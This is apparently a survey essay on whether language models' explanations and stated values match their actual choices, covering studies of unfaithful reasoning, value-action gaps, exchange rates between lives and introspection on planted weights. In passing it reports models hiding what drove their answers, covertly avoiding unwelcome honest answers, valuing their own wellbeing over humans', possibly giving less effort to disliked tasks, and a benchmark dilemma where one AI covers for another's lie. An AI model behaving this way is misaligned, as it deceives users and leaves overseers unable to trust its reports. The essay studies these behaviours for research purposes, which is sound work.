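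The researchers also gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one reasoning step that clearly changed the likely answer, compared with only 15% when it was given a hint that the writer was not in the wrong. The hint had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began. A response that mentioned the hint would pass the usual disclosure test, even though its reasoning might have had no effect on the answer.

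A reader can't easily tell which steps matter. Language models that judged the steps of mathematical solutions from the text alone did better than chance, but much worse than the precision of the measurements would allow. Training them helped considerably when the final answer was wrong, but only a little when it was right. Asking the original model to be more explicit may not help either. In a test on 100 items, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 explain why each step was necessary. The model wrote more steps, but the share that proved necessary rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

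A reasoning step may have no effect on a model's answer even when the reasoning isn't made up. If a case is easy, the model may reach the same answer by several routes, so no single step makes much difference. Du and colleagues found fewer influential steps on easier sets of problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that the concepts the models cited often had less causal effect on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Having several routes to the correct answer could explain this too. A textbook case of pneumonia may contain so many signs of the disease that removing the one the model cited leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

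### Explanations as a guide to the next case

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, rather than which reasoning step determined its answer. One model assessed, say, whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, who differed in at most two features, both with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible. For example, if accuracy rose from 70% without the explanation to 79% with it, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 30%.

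Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained some information about how the models decide. But in 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. Some errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same case. For Qwen3-32B, this inconsistency limited the possible score to about 78%, but its explanations scored 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

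Much of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced a model's explanation of its own answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Average scores fell by 2 to 4 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop was reliable for every model family, and Mayne and colleagues interpret it as a sign of privileged access. But it is small, and an outsider who knows the answer, like the guesser who picks among the favourable attributes, can supply most of what the model's own account provides.

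*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both human participants and model judges predict a model's behavior in new cases, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed those cases. The models in these studies had no evident reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for models that try to hide their reasoning.

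In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations helped most with diabetes, where the average score was 42.8%, and least with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, where it was 6.0%. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and said that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men.

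## General values and the worth of lives: what models endorse and what they pick

In the car dilemma, GPT-5.2 stated its principle only after it had chosen. Researchers can also ask a model for its principle before presenting any case, then check whether its choices follow that principle. Most studies that do this report a large gap between stated principles and choices, though much of the gap depends on how the studies ask the two questions.

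### A principle and its cases

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete variants. One question asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and GPT-4.1 answered yes. The researchers then gave the model a scenario in which it controlled a car that would hit five pedestrians unless the car swerved into one other person, and the model chose to swerve. When swerving would hit two other people, it chose to stay on course.

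The last answer doesn't contradict the principle, though Gu and colleagues count it as a deviation. The model had endorsed only sacrificing one person to save five, and it did that. Refusing to sacrifice two is consistent with it. The model's explanation, that swerving would actively harm people who were otherwise not at risk, is harder to defend because the same was true of the one person it had chosen to hit.

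The researchers asked each general question in ten paraphrases. The stated probability, q, is the share of answers that favour a principle, and p is the share of concrete variants in which the model chooses in line with it. The gap between q and p averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gap of 0.37 would mean, for example, that a model endorsing a principle in 90% of paraphrases followed it in only about 53% of concrete variants.

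They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory of how badly one probability distribution approximates another:

KL = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and the same shift produces a larger divergence when q is close to 0 or 1. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives 0.31, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives 0.18. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, from which Gu and colleagues infer that context changes GPT's internal principles more deeply. The divergence can't support that inference, because it is calculated only from the answers, and a model that answers the general questions more firmly gets a higher divergence for the same shift. If all ten paraphrases get the same answer and a single variant gets the opposite one, the divergence is infinite, so the averages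 also depend on how the researchers adjusted such cases. One of Gemini's entries pairs a shift of 0.312 with a divergence of zero, which is impossible. For these reasons, the plain differences are safer to rely on than the divergences.

Some of the general questions don't ask for the model's own priorities. For example, GPT-4.1 answered yes when asked whether people put looks ahead of money when choosing a partner. That answer is about people in general, so it doesn't conflict with the model's later choice of a richer partner over a more attractive one. Oddly, though, the model chose the richer partner when playing Kate and the more attractive one when playing Peter, although the partners' incomes and looks didn't change between the two roles. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention her sex.

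### Sixteen values in 3,000 dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison. In one of its dilemmas, an AI system that monitors research discovers that another AI system is overstating how well an experimental drug works. The monitoring system can report this, which serves truthfulness, or help with the lie, which serves collaboration and protects terminally ill children who will die without the drug.

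The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the dilemmas and label each option with the values that support it, choosing from 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. When a model picks an option, that option's values count as beating the other option's values. From these wins, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each value. Elo ratings are best known from chess and work much like the Bradley-Terry scores described earlier. To get a stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, covering every pair in both orders and five wordings.

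The rank correlation between the model's stated ranking and the ranking from its choices in the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked, but first in their choices.

With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. The results therefore show no detectable relation between what the models endorsed and what they chose, but they don't show that the models reversed their values. Privacy alone lowers each correlation by about 0.25, because its two ranks differ by 13 places. The rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n³ − n), where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is the number of values, so a difference of 13 places subtracts 6 × 169 / 4,080.

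Privacy may rank first partly because of how the dilemmas work. The researchers wanted them to cover seven kinds of misconduct, including privacy violation, so the option that protects privacy may often be the one that breaks no rules and deceives nobody. Every value on the winning side gains Elo rating, whether or not it decided the choice. The abstract question also leaves out how much is at stake. A model could rank privacy low because most privacy interests are minor, and still refuse to hand over someone's medical records.

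The values that models favor in their choices also depend on whom the action affects. Averaged over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. The abstract questions mention neither group, so one stated ranking could not match both sets of choices.

In the dilemmas, though, models differ in ways that their stated values may not reveal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 10th and 11th. When a student's essay contained a coded cry for help and the instructions covered only technical grading, the first two models reported it and the other two did not. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Huang and colleagues that found nearly perfect agreement between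 models on stated values, far more than between people, even though the models' behaviour often departed from those values. If every model states the same values, a school can't use those statements to predict which model would report the essay.

### Agreeing with a value and acting on it

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 settings, such as work in India or health in Nigeria. In a separate task, the models chose between two actions, one meant to express the value and one meant to go against it. For work in India, one model disagreed with "social power" and then picked the action in which it makes decisions for its team, delegates tasks and holds everyone to its timelines.

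The explanation attached to that action labels it as dominance, though many people would see it as running a team. If the model rejected power over others but chose the action as competent management, its two answers are consistent and the label is wrong. Human annotators judged 88% of a sample of the actions to be correct. Errors in the remaining 12% could account for a fair part of the gap, because the two answers conflicted in only 14–19% of the 7,392 combinations of setting and value.

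Shen and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score, makes the gap look much larger. It ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. Here, F1 is twice the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, divided by that same figure plus the number of mismatches. It leaves out cases in which the model accepted the value both times, which are the great majority. GPT-4o-mini's two answers matched 84.5% of the time. If 80% of the answers in each set were "agree" and the two sets were otherwise unrelated, they would match 68% of the time, so the model's statements do carry information about its choices.

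The direction of the mismatches also differed between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected the value and then picked the action expressing it. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite, endorsing the value and then picking the action against it, as people often do.

### Letting the model say that it depends

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though the format required one of two options. It did choose in the concrete cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much neutral answers affect the measured gap. They gave Chiu and colleagues' values and dilemmas to 24 models and, in some runs, accepted "equal preference" and "depends" as answers.

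When the models could give a neutral answer in the abstract comparisons, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. After the researchers discarded the neutral answers and ranked the values by the rest, the rankings matched the forced choices in the dilemmas much more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. At 0.7, roughly three in four pairs of values come in the same order in both rankings.

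Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness ahead of creativity but has no settled preference between respect and justice. If it is forced to choose, its arbitrary answer on respect and justice counts as much towards the ranking as its firm answer on truthfulness and creativity. If it can answer "equal", only the firm answer counts. So part of the gap that Chiu and colleagues measured probably came from making models rank values they had no real preference between.

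Accepting neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect, and for many models the correlation dropped to around zero or below. Many of those models answered "depends" or "equal preference" to most of the dilemmas, so the low correlations don't show that they acted against their values. If a model gives a neutral answer to 2,900 of 3,000 dilemmas, the remaining 100 determine the order of 16 values, and a few unusual cases can move a value from near the top to near the bottom.

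The mixed arrangement, which allows neutral answers to abstract questions but forces a choice in the dilemmas, is the closest to how an auditor would use a self-report. An auditor can accept a neutral answer to a general question, but a system that assigns hospital beds has to choose who gets one. The higher correlation still calls for some caution because it rests only on the comparisons where the model gave a non-neutral answer. These are often a minority and may not cover the conflict that comes up in practice.

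Forced-choice answers are also highly sensitive to framing and generalise poorly, according to Mahajan and colleagues, who cite *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell. Gu and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that models' answers about culture are inconsistent across prompts. If rewording a question changes which value a model picks, its choices contain no stable priority for a self-report to describe.

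Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by telling each model its own stated ranking before it saw the dilemmas. This helped a few small models slightly, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but lowered the correlation for many others. The Claude models consistently got worse. Mahajan and colleagues report that an earlier study by Liu and colleagues improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

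A ranking may be a poor instruction because it doesn't specify how much of one harm to accept to avoid another. A model told that truthfulness ranks second and protection fifth still has to decide whether a small lie is worse than a child's death. Some models in the triage experiments closely followed a requested cost ratio, which does specify that tradeoff.

### Choices that no ranking can predict

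Comparing rankings assumes that the choices have an order. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give an example in which they don't. A model judging the collateral damage from three military targets says that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tank, that destroying the tank is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making civilians watch.

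The model judges each of the three targets worse than one of the others, so its choices form a cycle, and any ranking gets at least one of the three choices wrong. Numerical scores have the same problem because they also put the targets in order. If the model makes each of these judgments 70% of the time, the best ranking is right 70%, 70% and 30% of the time on the three pairs, or 57% on average. An observer who remembers how the model usually decides each pair will be right 70% of the time.

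The researchers tested five models on violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, loyalty and sanctity, which make 21 pairs. They used vignettes at six levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of sampling answers. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the more probable answer on every pair. In only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, each of those matching answers had a probability of at least 90%.

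Thirty-six of the 60 sets of answers fit a ranking, far more than chance would produce. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible ways to answer 21 pairs fit one, or about one in 416. But the rankings were unstable. Swapping which situation came first changed the ranking, or whether one existed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap nearly reversed the ranking.

Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and all four put violations of physical care first and disloyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. The researchers call the pooled rankings an artefact. That seems too strong for averaging over the two presentation orders, which is the usual way to cancel out a bias towards whichever option comes first.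 Combining six sets of different vignettes is harder to justify, because it may be reasonable to rank a serious betrayal above a mild injury and a serious injury above a mild betrayal. Testing how well the pooled ranking predicts individual choices on new vignettes would settle the question.

The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and the vignettes within each set were broadly similar in severity, so many of the choices were probably close. Cycles are much rarer when the options differ more. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They combined the answers from both presentation orders, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

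### Exchange rates between lives

Choices as orderly as these let researchers estimate what a model would give up to get something else. Mazeika and colleagues used this to compare the value that models place on different people's lives. The model sees two outcomes, each involving some number of lives in some country, and answers only "A" or "B" to say which it would prefer. The researchers then treat each outcome's utility, or value to the model, as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that

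P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. For each country, they fit a curve that relates utility to the number of lives, N:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. If the curves have the same slope, a, and constants b₁ and b₂, one life in the first country is worth e^((b₁ − b₂) / a) lives in the second. With a slope of 1 and a difference of 2.3 between the constants, the rate is about ten to one.

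"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In a second comparison, based on quality-adjusted life years, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. The same method can compare animal species, using a goat, for example, as the unit.

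Dividing by the slope makes these rates easy to misread. Suppose a second model hardly responds to the number of lives and has a slope of 0.1. A difference of only 0.23 between the constants then gives the same rate of ten to one. If all the variances are 1, the first model prefers one Japanese life to one American life about 95% of the time, and the second does so about 56% of the time. The second model is nearly indifferent between the two countries, and its extreme exchange rate mostly reflects its weak response to the number of lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well, but a shallow curve can fit well too. Readers therefore need the slope, or the plain frequency of choices at equal numbers, to interpret the exchange rate.

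They write that GPT-4o "may deny preferring one country's population over another" if asked outright. They mention this in passing and did not measure it, so the size of the mismatch is unknown. The mismatch also depends on which of the two imaginary models GPT-4o resembles. If a model says all lives are equal but picks one country's people 56% of the time, its description of itself is only slightly wrong, and the forced choice gave it no way to answer that they are equal. The same description would be badly misleading from a model that picks them 95% of the time.

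Wang and colleagues object that many of the outcomes are abstract or unrealistic, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Users are also unlikely to ask a chatbot to trade American lives for Japanese lives at a fixed rate. But a small preference for one nationality could still matter if the same model ranked thousands of applicants for aid, so it would be worth testing whether the preference affects those rankings.

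### Whether a hypothetical choice counts as revealed

Mazeika and colleagues describe their method as mainly measuring stated preferences, because they ask the model which outcome it prefers. Chiu and colleagues call the answers to their dilemmas revealed preferences, because the model chooses an action in a detailed scenario. In both studies, the model picks one of two hypothetical options, and its answer has no consequences.

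Wang and colleagues argue that such choices are not revealed preferences in the economist's sense. In the car experiment, they say, the model was answering about a hypothetical case and had no plausible reason to think it was facing the choice. By their standard, a preference is revealed only when the model faces the consequences, so the experiments on allocating kidneys to patients would also measure stated preferences.

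Imaginary stakes don't obviously meet this standard either. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson tested eight models in 2024. On a scale of 1 to 100, the models rated their trust in human experts 5 to 31 points higher than their trust in algorithms. They then saw ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. The human was more accurate in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half, but the models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks. For predicting students' performance, they bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. For heart disease, they bet on the algorithm 53% of the time and on the human 35%.

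Bo and colleagues treat the bets as revealed preferences, though no money changed hands. A more serious problem is that the models had track records to go on when they bet, but not when they rated their trust. It is reasonable to trust cardiologists in general and still bet on an algorithm that has just done better, so only the bets on the less accurate algorithm are clearly mistakes.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

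Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose, so that the choice had a consequence. In the first experiment, both options were the same kind of task, but one was twice as long, with pairs ranging from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required outputs of equal length, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This difference was larger in models with greater general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and a less certain 0.58 among the nine that don't.

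In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions were real ones from Quora. The models preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting to making ethical judgments and recommending products. The researchers also estimated, in Elo points, the effect of particular features while holding other labelled features constant. The last column of the table converts these estimates into the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over a similar one at the reference level.

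| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| High potential for a helpful answer | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the third result covert sycophancy, because the models avoid telling people what they don't want to hear. Sycophancy is one possible explanation, but the models might also avoid such questions because they are harder to answer well. The labels are too rough to rule this out, because they came from the 20 models themselves, which agreed with one another only moderately.

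Nearly every model most preferred a set of questions that the researchers called "leisure". To create them, the researchers let the models write about whatever they liked, then used a language model to devise questions that would elicit similar text. The questions tended to invite reflection on abstract topics. The preference may be partly for the wording, because the leisure questions were written by a language model and the questions they were compared with came from people on Quora, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

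The third experiment used tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work from 44 occupations. The models preferred professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, with health care near the middle. The researchers cut off each task after 300 tokens, or word fragments, without telling the models beforehand. The models agreed with each other less on these tasks than on the questions.

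These experiments don't measure a gap between stated and revealed preferences, because they don't compare the models' choices with a general account of which tasks they like. They also don't show that having to do the task changes the choice. People choose more carefully when a choice is real because they care about what they will have to do, but whether a model cares in any similar way is part of what the experiments are meant to test. In each trial, the model writes its choice on the first line, before doing any of the work, just as it would if the question were hypothetical. Giving the same models the same pairs with and without the requirement to do the task would show whether the requirement matters. If the choices came out the same, hypothetical questions would predict what a model picks just as well.

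The evidence is mixed on whether a model's choices in one setting predict its behaviour in another, which is the more useful question for an auditor. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from models' direct choices and used them to predict the final round of economic games, where there is no later round to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

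Wang and colleagues, citing *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama and colleagues, 2026), also raise the possibility that models steer conversations towards tasks they prefer or put less effort into others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work better when offered outcomes they prefer. They estimated seven models' utilities for outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but offering preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the models' work, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. The models may already have been doing their best, or may not have treated the promised outcomes as real.

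## Planted priorities and internal evidence: whether models can know what they weigh

When nobody knows a model's priorities in advance, the model's sensible guess about them can be mistaken for self-knowledge. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a priority, which means training a model to choose according to randomly drawn weights. Most people looking for a flat want more space and higher ceilings, but a model trained this way is just as likely to prefer cramped rooms and low ceilings. Common sense is then wrong as often as it is right, so a model that reports its weights accurately must be using something it acquired in training.

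### From predicting answers to reporting weights

*Self-Interpretability*, by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, describes two earlier experiments that led to this design. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the comparison included a second model trained on the first one's behaviour, which is the kind of outside observer that a test of privileged access needs. But a model could pass this test by working out its response internally and then reporting some feature of it, even if it had no access to the reasons for that response.

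In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. When they asked the models trained on risky choices about their attitude to lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. This answer describes a tendency rather than a single response, but one word is a coarse description. The training may also have made the models more likely to call themselves risk-seeking, even if they had no access to the tendency.

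Plunkett and colleagues asked models to report their priorities as numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom always makes the same kind of decision. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differ on the same five attributes, and the character has a weight for each attribute, drawn uniformly from −100 to 100. A negative weight means that the character prefers less of the attribute.

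Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 40 for natural light, and two condos are equal on the other three attributes. Condo A is nine-tenths of the way up the range for area and eight-tenths for light, while condo B is two-tenths of the way up for area and three-tenths for light. A scores −72 + 32 = −40 and B scores −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth chooses B, which is smaller and darker.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices per character, 5,000 in all. The training examples included the choices but never the weights. They then gave each model 50 new choices per character and estimated its learned weights by logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

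In separate conversations, the models reported their weights ten times for each character, and the researchers averaged the answers. The averages correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the weights, so the trained models were not just repeating what most buyers want.

### Training models to report better

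The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They used the planted weights as the correct answers, rather than the weights the models had learned, because the differences between the two probably reflect leftover common sense, and they did not want to train the models merely to report those differences.

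Some of the improvement may come from learning how to use the answer scale. The model has to report how heavily it weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100, without being told what a negative weight means. A model that strongly prefers quiet hotels might report 90 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, when the regression gives −90. The model would learn the convention from fifty correct reports, which would raise the correlation even if the model knew no more about its weights than before. Counting the reports with only the sign wrong would show how much of the gain came from this.

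The training also improved reports of priorities that nobody had planted. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would pick, and had to rely on their own ideas of what each character would like. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This result is the most relevant to a hospital, whose model would come with priorities that nobody planted. But unplanted priorities can also be easier to guess. A model's idea of what Jean Valjean wants for breakfast comes largely from common sense, so a different model could probably report it fairly well, though the study doesn't test this. The training may have improved the models' knowledge of their own weights, or it may have taught them to turn a sensible guess into the required numbers.

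### What the correlations are worth to a user

A rough conversion makes these correlations easier to interpret. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that a report gets the direction of a weight right, meaning whether the model prefers more or less of the attribute, is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. The same formula gives the approximate share of choices that the reported weights would predict, provided that the model always follows its learned weights and the options differ at random. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin, and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. The table applies the formula to the planted-priority results.

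| Source of the weights | GPT-4o, correlation with learned weights | GPT-4o, choices predicted | GPT-4o-mini, correlation with learned weights | GPT-4o-mini, choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports | 0.10 | 53% | −0.01 | 50% |
| Reports after learning the weights | 0.54 | 68% | 0.50 | 67% |
| Reports after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 77% | 0.75 | 77% |
| The planted weights themselves | 0.84 | 82% | 0.87 | 84% |

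A user who relied on GPT-4o's reports would therefore get about one choice in three wrong, or just under one in four after the extra training. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the trained models are about as accurate as people, because the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80. But the models were trained for their task, and the human figure is the best result from a different task. The models' figures are also averages over 500 weights, so a user can't tell from them which reports are wrong. Since each reported weight is an average of ten answers, a single answer would probably be less accurate.

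The regression estimates five weights from only 50 choices, and its errors make the models' reports look somewhat less accurate than they are. These errors can't be very large, because the estimated weights correlate with the planted weights at 0.84. If the errors in the reports and the regression are unrelated, correcting for the largest regression error consistent with that figure would raise GPT-4o's correlation from 0.54 to at most 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64. At 0.64, the reports would predict 72% of choices instead of 68%.

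The last row of the table shows why accurate reports don't by themselves establish privileged access. Someone who knew the planted weights could describe the models' choices better than the models could. Someone who saw only the 50 training choices for each character could probably do so too, by running a regression on them. The experiment rules out common sense as the source of the reports, but it doesn't rule out that an outside observer with the same evidence could describe the choices equally well.

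The models may also have learned separately, from the same examples, how to choose for Macbeth and how to describe his tastes. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training could have produced accurate reports as a side effect, without any introspection by the model. The reports would then be correct, but the weights behind the choices would not have produced them. These possibilities are hard to distinguish from behaviour alone, so researchers have begun to look inside the models.

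### Where a planted priority has to be

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They count a report as introspection only if it is both. If a patient correctly says that her knee hurts because of arthritis, but is only repeating a neighbour's guess, her report is faithful but not grounded.

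They repeated the planted-weights experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models whose internals anyone can inspect, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a model's layers. They calculated two correlations. Decision performance compares the planted weights with those estimated from the model's choices. Faithfulness compares the weights estimated from the model's choices with those the model reports. They never trained the models on reports.

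Models of every size reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before the training, all but the smallest had shown some faithfulness, probably because their choices and reports drew on the same common sense. After the training, only the largest model began to recover that initial level. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness, so their reports tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

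With better training settings, the largest model eventually reported its weights well, but long after it had learned to choose by them. After 1,000 training steps, its decision performance was 0.82 and its faithfulness about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, they were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore follow a priority quite reliably while still reporting it very poorly.

The delay doesn't occur in every model. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training configurations across two sizes of Gemma 4, another open model family. In some runs of the larger model, choices and reports improved together. In the other runs that reached strong decision performance, faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below. Even in Qwen3, reports were comparatively faithful early in training when the researchers let the model reason before answering. It may have worked through imagined choices and inferred the weights from them,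 much as an outside observer would.

To locate the planted priorities, the researchers removed the adapter from one layer after another. Qwen3-32B processes text through 64 layers in sequence, and the priorities were five or six layers earlier in the version with faithful reports than in the version with unfaithful ones. This suggested that for faithful reports, a priority might have to come early enough that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use it.

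An experiment on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers, supports this. When the researchers trained adapters on all the layers, the model could not report the planted weights. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful, and its choices still followed the planted weights well. When they trained only later layers, faithfulness was around zero or negative. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two versions of the larger model, because the researchers controlled which layers could learn the priority, and this changed how well the model reported it.

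*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) also found that models had more difficulty reporting features from late layers. The study found that models can be trained to make reports that depend on their internal states. It did not test for privileged access, because its set-up offered no sensible way to have a different model make the same reports.

### Whether a report and a choice share a mechanism

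If a report is grounded, the parts of the model that produce it should overlap with those that produce the choice. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained two small adapters on the same data for each of 32 new characters, one on top of the 3,000-step version of Qwen3-32B and the other on top of the 1,000-step version. Both adapters in each pair produced good choices, but only the one on the 3,000-step version produced faithful reports.

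The researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of an adapter contributes to an output. They scaled the adapter from off to on and divided the resulting change in the model's predictions among the adapter's parts. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. The similarity is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

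The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Contributions to the report peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to the choice also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. This fits the idea that an unfaithful model forms its report before reaching the layers that determine its choice.

Attribution scores only approximate the effect of changing a model, so the researchers also measured that effect directly. They kept the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, turned off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report and the choices it describes can have a common cause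 inside a model.

The 32 pairs are less independent than they look, because all the faithful models share the 3,000-step version and all the unfaithful ones share the 1,000-step version. Every pair therefore compares the same two stages of training, and longer training might increase the overlap between the tasks for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. A second analysis avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the 1,000-step version. Characters with more overlap got more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. Several independently trained versions of each type would be a much better test.

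The measure also can't establish whether an individual model is faithful, because the scores of faithful and unfaithful models overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen faithful model scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a mechanism unconnected to its choices. The method is attractive because researchers can apply it without understanding the model's report, but so far it has worked only with simple planted weights and small adapters.

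### Doing one thing and describing another

Addition offers a clearer case of an ungrounded report, because researchers know both the right answer and the usual way of getting it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer and the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95.

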